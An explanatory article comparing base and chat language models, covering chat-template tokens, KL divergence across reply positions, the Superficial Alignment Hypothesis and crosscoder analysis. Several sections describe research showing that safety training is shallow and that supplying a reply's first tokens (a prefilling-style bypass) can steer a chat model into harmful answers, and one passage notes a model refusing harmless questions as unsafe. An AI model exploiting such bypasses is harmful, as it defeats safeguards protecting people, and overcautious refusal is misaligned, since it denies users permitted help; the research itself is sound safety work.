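# Where base and chat language models differ: template tokens and the first tokens of a reply

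## What is compared when a base model is set against its chat version?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. Google DeepMind's *Tokenizer*, a tutorial for the company's openly available Gemma models, splits "Derinkuyu is an underground city." into eight tokens. The rare name takes three ("Der", "ink", "uyu"), and each later word takes one, which includes the space before it.

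The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, gives a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. The model puts a probability on every one of them at every step. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

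$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of general text, so its continuation of a question is often not an answer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that base models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions, add loosely related context, or answer badly. Lambert gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both continuations open with the same name and differ only after it. Reading two outputs side by side doesn't reliably show where the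 models differ, so researchers compare them token by token.

A chat model is the same model after further training to answer users. Lambert divides that training into three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good replies, with the same next-token objective as before but usually scored on the reply only.
- Preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form, makes the replies that people prefer more probable than the ones they reject.
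- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces replies that pass an objective check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

The first method alone changes a lot. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with about a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

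Real models don't always fit these definitions exactly. The Gemma Team trained the Gemma 2 chat models with the first two methods, then averaged several of the resulting models. The 2-billion-parameter base model learned to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, rather than learning from the actual next token as an ordinary base model does. Papers also use several names for each kind of model. Base models are called "untuned", "unaligned" or "pretrained", and chat models are called "aligned", "instruct" or "instruction-tuned".

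### One prompt, position by position

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. According to the first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), the model's tokenizer reserves control tokens for this purpose.

Suppose a user types "Name an underground city." and the model answers with the sentence about Derinkuyu. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the templates for several model families, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* documents Gemma's. The sequence, including the marker that opens every input, is as follows.

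| Position | Token | Name of the position | Information about the request it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-sequence marker | opening template token | none |
| 2 | start-of-turn marker | opening template token | none |
| 3 | the word "user" | opening template token | none |
| 4 | line break | opening template token | none |
| 5 | "Name" | request | first word |
| 6 | "an" | request | first two words |
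| 7 | "underground" | request | first three words |
| 8 | "city" | request | all four words |
| 9 | full stop | last token of the request | all |
| 10 | end-of-turn marker | post-instruction token | all |
| 11 | line break | post-instruction token | all |
| 12 | start-of-turn marker | post-instruction token | all |
| 13 | the word "model" | post-instruction token | all |
| 14 | line break | last post-instruction token | all |
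| 15 | "Der" | response token 1 | all |
| 16 | "ink" | response token 2 | all |
| 17 | "uyu" | response token 3 | all |

The user wrote the tokens at positions 5 to 9, and software supplied the other nine of the first fourteen. The model generates everything from position 15 on, including one more template token, the marker that ends its turn.

Arditi and colleagues call positions 10 to 14 the "post-instruction tokens". Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call the same positions the "template region", so in that paper "template" leaves out positions 1 to 4. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, single out the last token of the request (here position 9) and the last post-instruction token (here position 14).

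Other model families use different markers for the same purpose. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that a Llama 3 prompt always ends with a header naming the assistant as the next speaker, which again makes five post-instruction tokens. Base models have no such format. Meta's prompt for the Llama 3.1 base model is a beginning-of-text marker followed by plain text.

Neither chat-formatted text nor plain text suits both models. The chat format contains markers that may be rare in the base model's training data. According to the first Gemma report, text without the template is out of distribution for the chat model (unlike its training data) and will very likely make its output worse.

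Newer templates also complicate the names. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes different markers from those of the older template in the table, and with thinking mode on, the model's turn opens with reasoning that applications usually hide from the user. "The first response tokens" could then mean the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. In the older template, these are the same place.

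### Layers, activations and causal attention

The models in question are transformers, stacks of layers that process all positions of a text. At each layer and each position the model holds a vector of numbers, the activation. It starts as a learned vector for the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network (the MLP) that works on that position alone. Leaving out some details, Arditi and colleagues write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

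$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}=x_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)}=\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at each position into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. The fourteen-token prompt above therefore gives 364 activations, or more than 800,000 numbers, before the model produces any of its reply.

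The subscript $1{:}i$ in the formula is easy to skip over, and much of what follows depends on it. It means that attention at position $i$ draws on positions 1 to $i$ and never on later ones. This is causal attention. The request in the example begins at position 5, so the activations at positions 1 to 4 are exactly the same whether the user asks for a city or for a bomb recipe. Leong and colleagues leave the opening tokens out of their analysis for this reason. (In a longer conversation the tokens that open the second user turn can carry information about the first turn, but still none about the request that comes after them.)

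Positions 10 to 14 come after the whole request and can attend to all of it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the last token of the request, at position 9, can do the same, so position 14 has no more of the user's words to draw on. If the two positions hold different information, the difference has to come from the template tokens between them and what the model learned to associate with those tokens during training. The architecture guarantees only access to the request, so it takes an experiment to determine whether a given line break holds a summary of it.

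Causal attention also prevents activations at positions 1 to 4 from depending on the user's request, which comes later. The gap between base and chat activations at these positions may be large, but it is the same for every request. It can give later positions the information that a chat is under way, but no information about what the user wants.

### Two kinds of comparison

One way to compare the models is to feed both the same text and record their next-token distributions at every position. The text has to be the same because if each model wrote its own reply, the replies would diverge after the first different word, and the twentieth token of one would have no counterpart in the other. Lin and colleagues use the reply that the chat model writes when it always picks its most probable token. At each step, they give the base model the request plus the reply so far and record its prediction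 for the next token.

The text used to compare the two models need not come from either of them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use harmful answers written by a third model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken. They therefore measure how far the two models' predictions differ within answers that a well-behaved chat model would almost never produce, whereas Lin and colleagues measure how closely the base model's predictions match the chat model's own replies.

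The other kind of comparison uses the models' internal activations. Both models process the same text, and the researcher takes the activation at the same layer and token from each. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the base and chat versions of the smallest Gemma 2 model this way, using a mixture of web text and chats and taking activations at layer 13, halfway through the model.

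Both kinds of comparison depend on what the two models share. They use the same tokenizer, so a text splits into the same tokens for both, and their output distributions cover the same vocabulary and can be compared entry by entry. They also have the same architecture, so both have a layer 13, and the vectors there have the same length. Finally, the chat model starts from the base model's weights, so it is reasonable, though not certain, to expect that most directions keep their meaning. Two models trained separately from scratch could use the 2,304 numbers in each vector in unrelated ways.

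For predictions, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, computed at each position separately. With $x_{<t}$ for the text before position $t$ and $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}_t(\text{chat}\,\|\,\text{base})=\sum_{v}P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models' distributions agree, and it grows as the base model gives less probability to tokens that the chat model favours. It is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm.

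A small case shows the scale. Arditi and colleagues found that each chat model begins its refusals with a few set phrases, and for the Gemma and Llama families the first token is "I", as in "I cannot". Suppose that after some harmful request the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{chat}\,\|\,\text{base})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.354-0.208\approx 1.15\text{ nats}.$$

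KL divergence depends on the order of the models, and swapping them here gives about 1.36 nats. It also has no upper limit. If the base model gave "I" a probability of only 0.001 and "Sure" the rest, the result in the original order would be about 5.9 nats. A few positions where the base model gives almost no probability to the chat model's most likely token can therefore dominate an average over a whole reply.

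The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their even mixture, which makes it symmetric and caps it at $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the first example it is about 0.28.

### Three claims about where the difference lies

Comparisons like this, along with experiments on chat models alone, have led to three claims. One is about template tokens in general. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that represents both models' activations with one set of features, and found that many features specific to the chat model are active mainly on template tokens.

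Leong and colleagues make a narrower argument, that chat models' decisions to refuse or comply rest too heavily on information gathered at the post-instruction positions. Their experiments compare harmful and harmless requests within chat models and include no base model, so separate evidence is needed to show that training changed the model at those positions.

Lin et al. and Qi et al. both report that the base and chat models' predictions differ most over the first tokens of the reply and much less later on.

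The last two claims overlap at one point. A model predicts each token from the activation at the position before it, so the distribution for response token 1 comes from the activation at position 14, the last post-instruction token. A high KL divergence at response token 1 and a changed activation at the end of the template may therefore be two measurements of the same difference. From response token 2 onward, the prediction comes from a position inside the reply, which can still attend to the template.

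## Where in a response do the two models' predictions differ?

The claim that predictions differ most at the start of a reply rests mainly on two experiments. Lin and colleagues published the first in December 2023, using mostly ordinary requests, and Qi and colleagues published the second in June 2024, using only harmful ones. The models they tested (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the first Gemma) are several generations old, so the numbers are best treated as a record of those models rather than a description of current ones. Measurements on newer models are less complete.

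### Ranking the chat model's tokens under the base model

Lin and colleagues have the base model predict each token of the chat model's greedy reply, the one built from its most probable token at every step. For a request $q$ and a reply $o_1,o_2,\dots$, they sort the vocabulary at each position by the base model's probabilities. The place of the chat model's token in that list is its base rank:

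$$\eta_t=1+\#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v\mid q,o_{<t})>P_{\text{base}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\}.$$

The rank puts each position into one of three classes:

- At an unshifted position ($\eta_t=1$), the base model's most probable token is the same as the chat model's.
- At a marginal position ($1<\eta_t\le 3$), the chat model's token comes second or third for the base model.
- At a shifted position ($\eta_t>3$), the base model would be unlikely to produce the chat model's token.

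One example asks who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the chat model gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gives "writers" 58% and "artists" only 13%. The position is marginal because the chat model's top choice, "artists", ranks third in the base model. The KL divergence there is about 0.44 nats. The choice between the two words doesn't change the names given for Superman's creators.

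A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes a lot. If the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and the chat model gives the same token 0.99, the position is unshifted, yet the KL divergence is at least 1.1 nats. A high share of unshifted positions therefore means that the two models would mostly pick the same next token under greedy decoding, but their distributions could still be quite different.

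Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 requests from existing test sets, of which 800 test helpfulness and 200 are red-teaming requests, which try to draw out something harmful. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, an average of 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which implies that 7.8% were shifted. That is slightly above the 5% to 7% they report across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including this one. Of the three chat models, only Llama 2 Chat had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, so the small shifted share doesn't depend on preference training.

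The differences also shrink as the reply goes on. Averaged over the 1,000 requests, the KL divergence falls with position, while the base model's probability for the chat model's token rises close to 1 near the end. The average base rank drops below 5 soon after the fifth token.

The two models disagree most often at the start of a reply, but most of the shifted positions come after the first few tokens because the rest of the reply is much longer. Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 247 words per reply on these requests, which is at least 247 tokens. At the 7.8% rate, that gives about 19 shifted positions per reply. Even if all of the first ten tokens were shifted, nearly half of the shifted positions would come later.

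### Style words and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

The shifted tokens are mostly words that organise a reply or set its tone. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open a reply, and "Here" and "1" introduce a list. "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", often begins a reminder near the end, which accounts for some of the late disagreements. Tokens such as "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" also shift often, as expected when a fifth of the requests are red-teaming. Factual words usually don't shift. In a reply about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all unshifted. But the base model already had the chat model's opening in its context by then, and Lin and colleagues point out that such an opening is enough to make it answer fluently.

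They took this as direct support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues had proposed seven months earlier in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the next-token training that produces the base model, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

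If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a chat model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and replies, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, human annotators rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. The model did less well on safety, responding safely to just 6 of 10 malicious test prompts. Only 13 of its training requests were toxic or malevolent.

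This evidence is indirect, since it shows how little data the training needs but doesn't show what the training changes. Token ranks address that question. Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same change without training. They put a fixed prompt, URIAL, in front of each request. It contains a general instruction and three sample exchanges in the style of a chat assistant, 1,011 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, and its official chat version averaged 4.44. For Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored higher, 4.47 against 4.33, but the same base model had scored 2.90 with only a bare question-and-answer layout.

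So the base model does seem capable of much of what makes a chat model useful. It is less clear that fine-tuning is "superficial", because counting tokens gives each one the same weight, and one early token can determine the whole answer. In an example from the same paper, Mistral 7B Instruct was asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name and began with "No", which is false. The base model with the URIAL prompt began with "Yes" and went on to name Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had caused the model to lose this knowledge.

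Later work has also questioned the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments with prompts or small datasets show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that key terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too loosely defined for the hypothesis to be tested. Its supporters have variously pointed to training on few examples, updates of few parameters and prompting, which are different properties. The paper proposes a more precise definition based on algorithmic information theory.

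The token evidence has a similar problem of definition, because Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers as "stylistic" tokens. That seems fair for a harmless request, but when the request is for help with a burglary, whether the reply opens with "I cannot" or "Sure" is the most important thing about it.

### Disagreement and the base model's uncertainty

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, repeated the ranking on Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took 200 requests each from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and Lin and colleagues' request set. They tested whether the base model's probabilities could predict where the chat model's prediction would differ.

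The base model's confidence in its top token largely predicts where the two models differ. On the mathematics problems, when the base Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the chat version's top token was different more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top-token probability below 0.5 in the base model, but they included over 80% of the positions where the two models' top tokens differed.

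Fei and colleagues used this to build a system. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token drops below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. In most cases, about 10% of the final tokens came from the small model. The average scores over eleven benchmarks were as follows.

| Family | Large base model alone | Large base model with inserted words | Large chat model |
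|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 33.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 12.4 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

This experiment is stronger evidence than a count of shifted tokens because it changes the tokens and measures the effect. When a small chat model supplied one word in ten, the large base model did about as well as its own chat version. Some of the gain may come from format, though. Gemma 2 27B alone solved only 6.7% of the mathematics problems, which almost certainly understates its arithmetic ability, and the small model also determined when the reply ended.

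The system also did much better on these benchmarks than the URIAL prompt. With URIAL, OLMo averaged 16.2, well below its score with no help, partly because it refused harmless questions as unsafe. The words that make a base model behave like a chat model apparently have to suit the request, so one fixed prompt can't always replace them.

Uncertainty and position are different things, but they are linked. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has, on average, at each step of a reply. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over replies $Y$ of length $N$ to a prompt $x$, the branching factor is

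$$B=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big).$$

A branching factor of 12 corresponds to an even choice among 12 tokens at every step. One study sampled 50 replies per prompt, dropping the least likely tokens at each step, and computed the branching factor separately for each stretch of five tokens. Llama 3 70B generally had a branching factor two to five times that of its chat version. The gap was widest at the start of the reply, where it could be tenfold, for example 12 versus 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 roughly corresponds to one token having 95% of the probability and another having 5%.

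In both models the factor usually falls as the reply gets longer. Based on an experiment that substituted one opening for another, Yang and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to generation itself, in which each token narrows what can follow, and treat it as separate from alignment. Together with the result from Fei and colleagues, this suggests a partial explanation for the falling KL curve. Base models become more certain as a reply goes on, and where they are certain, the chat model tends to pick the same token. KL would then decline somewhat with position even if training had done nothing special to the opening.

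### Harmful requests and refusal openings

Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Each chat model's refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

To measure how much these phrases affect a reply, the researchers began a base model's reply with a refusal opening and let the model continue. GPT-4 then rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 5. The percentages below are the share of replies it rated as harmful.

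| Opening placed in the base model's reply | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a prefilled opening, the chat versions scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma). By this measure, a base model with no safety training is about as safe as a chat model once someone else writes the first five words of its reply. "I apologize" alone has a smaller effect, presumably because an apology can lead into many things besides a refusal. Qi and colleagues attribute the effect of these openings to pretraining. In ordinary text, people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, and the base model will have learned that pattern.

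The measure is coarse: only replies with the worst score, 5, are classed as harmful, so a rambling or mildly harmful continuation counts as safe. More importantly, the test shows only that safety training could get most of its effect by making a refusal opening more probable. The training might also have changed a great deal else.

The KL divergence between the base and chat models at each token position shows where training changed the predictions. On harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, in both the Llama and Gemma families.

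A little arithmetic shows why a change at the start could be enough to suppress harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never produces the harmful answer on its own, but if anything supplies the first token, the rest is certain to follow. Real chat models are less extreme, but the shape of the curve shows the same tendency.

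### What the two experiments have in common

The two curves look alike and are often cited together. They come from rather different designs.

| | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000, of which 200 are red-teaming | 330, all harmful |
| Reply on which the models are compared | the chat model's own greedy reply | a harmful answer from another model |
| Measures | base rank, base probability, KL divergence | KL divergence |
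| Meaning of a low value late in the reply | the base model continues a chat-style reply much as the chat model would | the chat model continues a harmful answer much as the base model would |

At response token 1, both designs compare the two models on the request alone, so the source of the reply doesn't affect the KL divergence. From response token 2 onward, the models' predictions also depend on the earlier reply tokens, so the two designs measure different things.

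The two models' inputs may also differ in layout. Lin and colleagues gave the chat model its official template and the base model a plain layout with headings for the query and the answer. In the Superman example, the chat model's prompt also contained a long instruction to be helpful and safe, which the base model did not receive. These mismatches could explain some of the difference at the first token.

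Qi and colleagues describe safety training as spending most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. There is an exact sense in which divergence adds up like a budget, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states the identity. For two models $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{X_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid X_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid X_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If $P$ is the chat model and the preceding text is sampled from it, the divergences at each position add up to the total divergence over whole replies. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the areas under their curve aren't shares of that total. The curve shows how the chat model behaves on text it would rarely produce. The greedy replies come closer to meeting the sampling condition because the chat model wrote them, but it always took the most probable token instead of sampling.

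In all these results, the text already written seems to determine most of what both models predict next, so the effects of their different training show most at the opening of a reply. Base models continue a helpful reply much as a chat model would, and they mostly continue a refusal as a refusal. Once a harmful answer is under way, a chat model's predictions for the later tokens are closer to the base model's.

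### Measurements on newer models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the harmful-request curve. For Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI, the KL divergence between the chat and base models starts at about 1.8 and declines to about 0.5. The 2023 pattern therefore also appears in the next generation of Llama models, although the divergence remains well above zero late in the response.

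They also compared harmful with ordinary requests in one set-up, which neither of the earlier experiments did. At each position they counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. On harmful requests with an adversarial opening, the count fell from 45 in the first three positions to 35 from about the fifteenth position on. On ordinary requests it was lower throughout, falling from 30 to 25. The most frequent of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were openly harmful. The count paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, which started from a different base model, so chat training can't account for all of the gap.

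The clearest numbers for 2026 models cover only the first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 4 31B on GSM8K. It defines the first token as the first meaningful one after any white space or control markers, including the marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. The chat model put 99.5% of its probability on a single opener and about 0.00003% on the twentieth most likely. The base model's distribution was much more spread out. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B put 97.4% on its most likely opener.

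Kim and No then forced each Gemma model to begin with a less likely opener. The chat model solved 96.63% of the problems when it had to start with its twentieth choice, against 96.66% with its first. The base model dropped from 70.01% to 55.30%. So the chat model's near-certainty about how to begin has almost nothing to do with getting the answer right, at least on school mathematics. With refusals, by contrast, a few opening words changed the outcome of most replies, so the strength of a model's preference for an opener is evidently a poor guide to how much the opener affects the result.

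Beyond the first token, it is harder to chart where newer models' predictions differ from those of their base models, because many newer models reason before they answer and the reasoning varies in length. Position 200 may be in the middle of a calculation in one reply and in the conclusion of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which reuses the rank classes of Lin and colleagues, warns that absolute positions can mislead for this reason.

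Overall shares avoid that problem, but they don't show where in a response the shifts occur. *The Imitation Game* (2026) trained models on reasoning examples derived from code and ranked their tokens by probability under the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the figures for the 2023 chat models. After GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same problem against each other, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% were shifted.

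GRPO also shifted different words, mainly terms of computation and reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised fine-tuning on mathematics shifted many kinds of words, including ones irrelevant to the task. The shifts in greetings and courtesies seem to come from training a model to be an assistant, and other kinds of training shift other words.

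Two safety methods from late 2026 produce divergence curves that don't drop after the opening of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety questions in their reasoning. On safety data, the KL divergence from the starting model stays high across positions in both the reasoning and the final answer, while on general data it stays very low. The starting model appears to have been able to reason already, so the curve probably shows only the effect of the safety training, not the earlier change from base model to assistant.

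*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates those two steps. Its models first write an assessment of the request, then a token that records the decision to help or refuse. The paper compares a safety-trained version, a version without the safety training, and the base model. Both trained versions differ sharply from the base model at the first position, because they begin with an assessment while the base model begins to answer, and they remain different throughout the response. The difference between the two trained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision token and then fades. In these models, safety training therefore has its largest effect well after the first response tokens.

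## Which internal features separate the two models, and on which tokens do they fire?

Next-token probabilities are the output of a long computation and don't show which part of it chat training changed. To find out, researchers compare the two models' activations. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, subtracting one activation from the other gives a list of 2,304 numbers, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning some combination of all 2,304 numbers. A model can then represent far more than 2,304 concepts, provided that only a few are in use at any one token.

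A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover such directions from one model's activations. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which extends the idea to two models. Minder and colleagues, in a paper first released in April 2025, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

### One encoding and two decoders

A crosscoder reads both models' activations at the same token and layer. From this pair, $\mathbf h^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf h^{\text{chat}}$, its encoder computes one strength for each latent $j$:

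$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf h^{\text{base}}+\mathbf e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big).$$

Training sets the vectors $\mathbf e_j$ and the numbers $b_j$. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent either is zero on a token or fires with a positive strength. Training also pushes nearly all latents to zero on any given token.

Each latent has two decoder vectors, one per model. The crosscoder rebuilds each activation by adding up the vectors of the latents that fire, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant vector:

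$$\tilde{\mathbf h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}+\mathbf b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chats. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fire on an average token.

The strengths are shared, so a latent can't fire for one model and stay silent for the other. Only the decoder vectors can differ. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10, its chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. It adds a vector of length 10 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 1 to the base reconstruction, so it does nearly all its work for the chat model. The relative decoder norm puts this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

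$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

In the example it is 0.95. The cut-offs below sort latents into three groups and leave out those that fall between the ranges. The two columns of counts come from two ways of training the crosscoder on the same models.

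| Group | Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

"Chat-only" is a matter of degree. The cut-off of 0.9 includes any latent whose base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. The highest value in the BatchTopK crosscoder is 0.953, so even the most chat-specific latent has a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector. The chat model's activations are also larger overall, which shifts the whole distribution towards the chat-only end. This may partly explain why there are 134 chat-only latents and only 5 base-only ones.

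### Two faults in the original training method

The larger discrepancy in the table is between 3,176 chat-only latents and 134. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, recall that most of the 3,176 looked like noise when they examined them. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which the original crosscoder uses to keep most latents silent:

$$\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

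Training minimises this penalty, weighted by $\mu$, together with the reconstruction errors. The penalty depends on the total strength of the latents, weighted by the lengths of their vectors, not on how many fire. This can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept, but the base model does so more weakly. Giving the latent a base vector would slightly reduce the base model's reconstruction error but increase the penalty. If the added penalty is larger than the reduction in error, training shrinks the base vector to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, although the concept is present in the base activations and becomes part of their reconstruction error.

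The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept between separate latents. Suppose a concept has strength 3 and both of its decoder vectors have length 1. A single shared latent has a penalty of $3\times(1+1)=6$, before multiplying by the weight $\mu$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same two vectors have a combined penalty of $3\times(0+1)+3\times(1+0)=6$. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

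Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly parallel vectors. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Some of these pairs may therefore reflect a real change in when the models use a concept, even though the concept is not new.

To detect both faults, they developed latent scaling. It sets aside the latent's base vector and measures how well its chat vector would explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to. For a target $\mathbf y$, the best multiplier is

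$$\beta_j=\underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf y_i\big\|^2.$$

The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ compares the values of $\beta_j$ computed with each model's activations as the target. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In the simplest case, where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta_j$ is that strength times the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. If the strength is the same in both models, and the concept is present on every firing for the chat model but only 60% of firings for the base model, the ratio is 0.6.

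Fitting the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to the reconstruction error shows which fault is responsible. If the latent explains much of the error, its base vector has shrunk. If it explains much of the reconstruction, other latents represent the same information in the base model.

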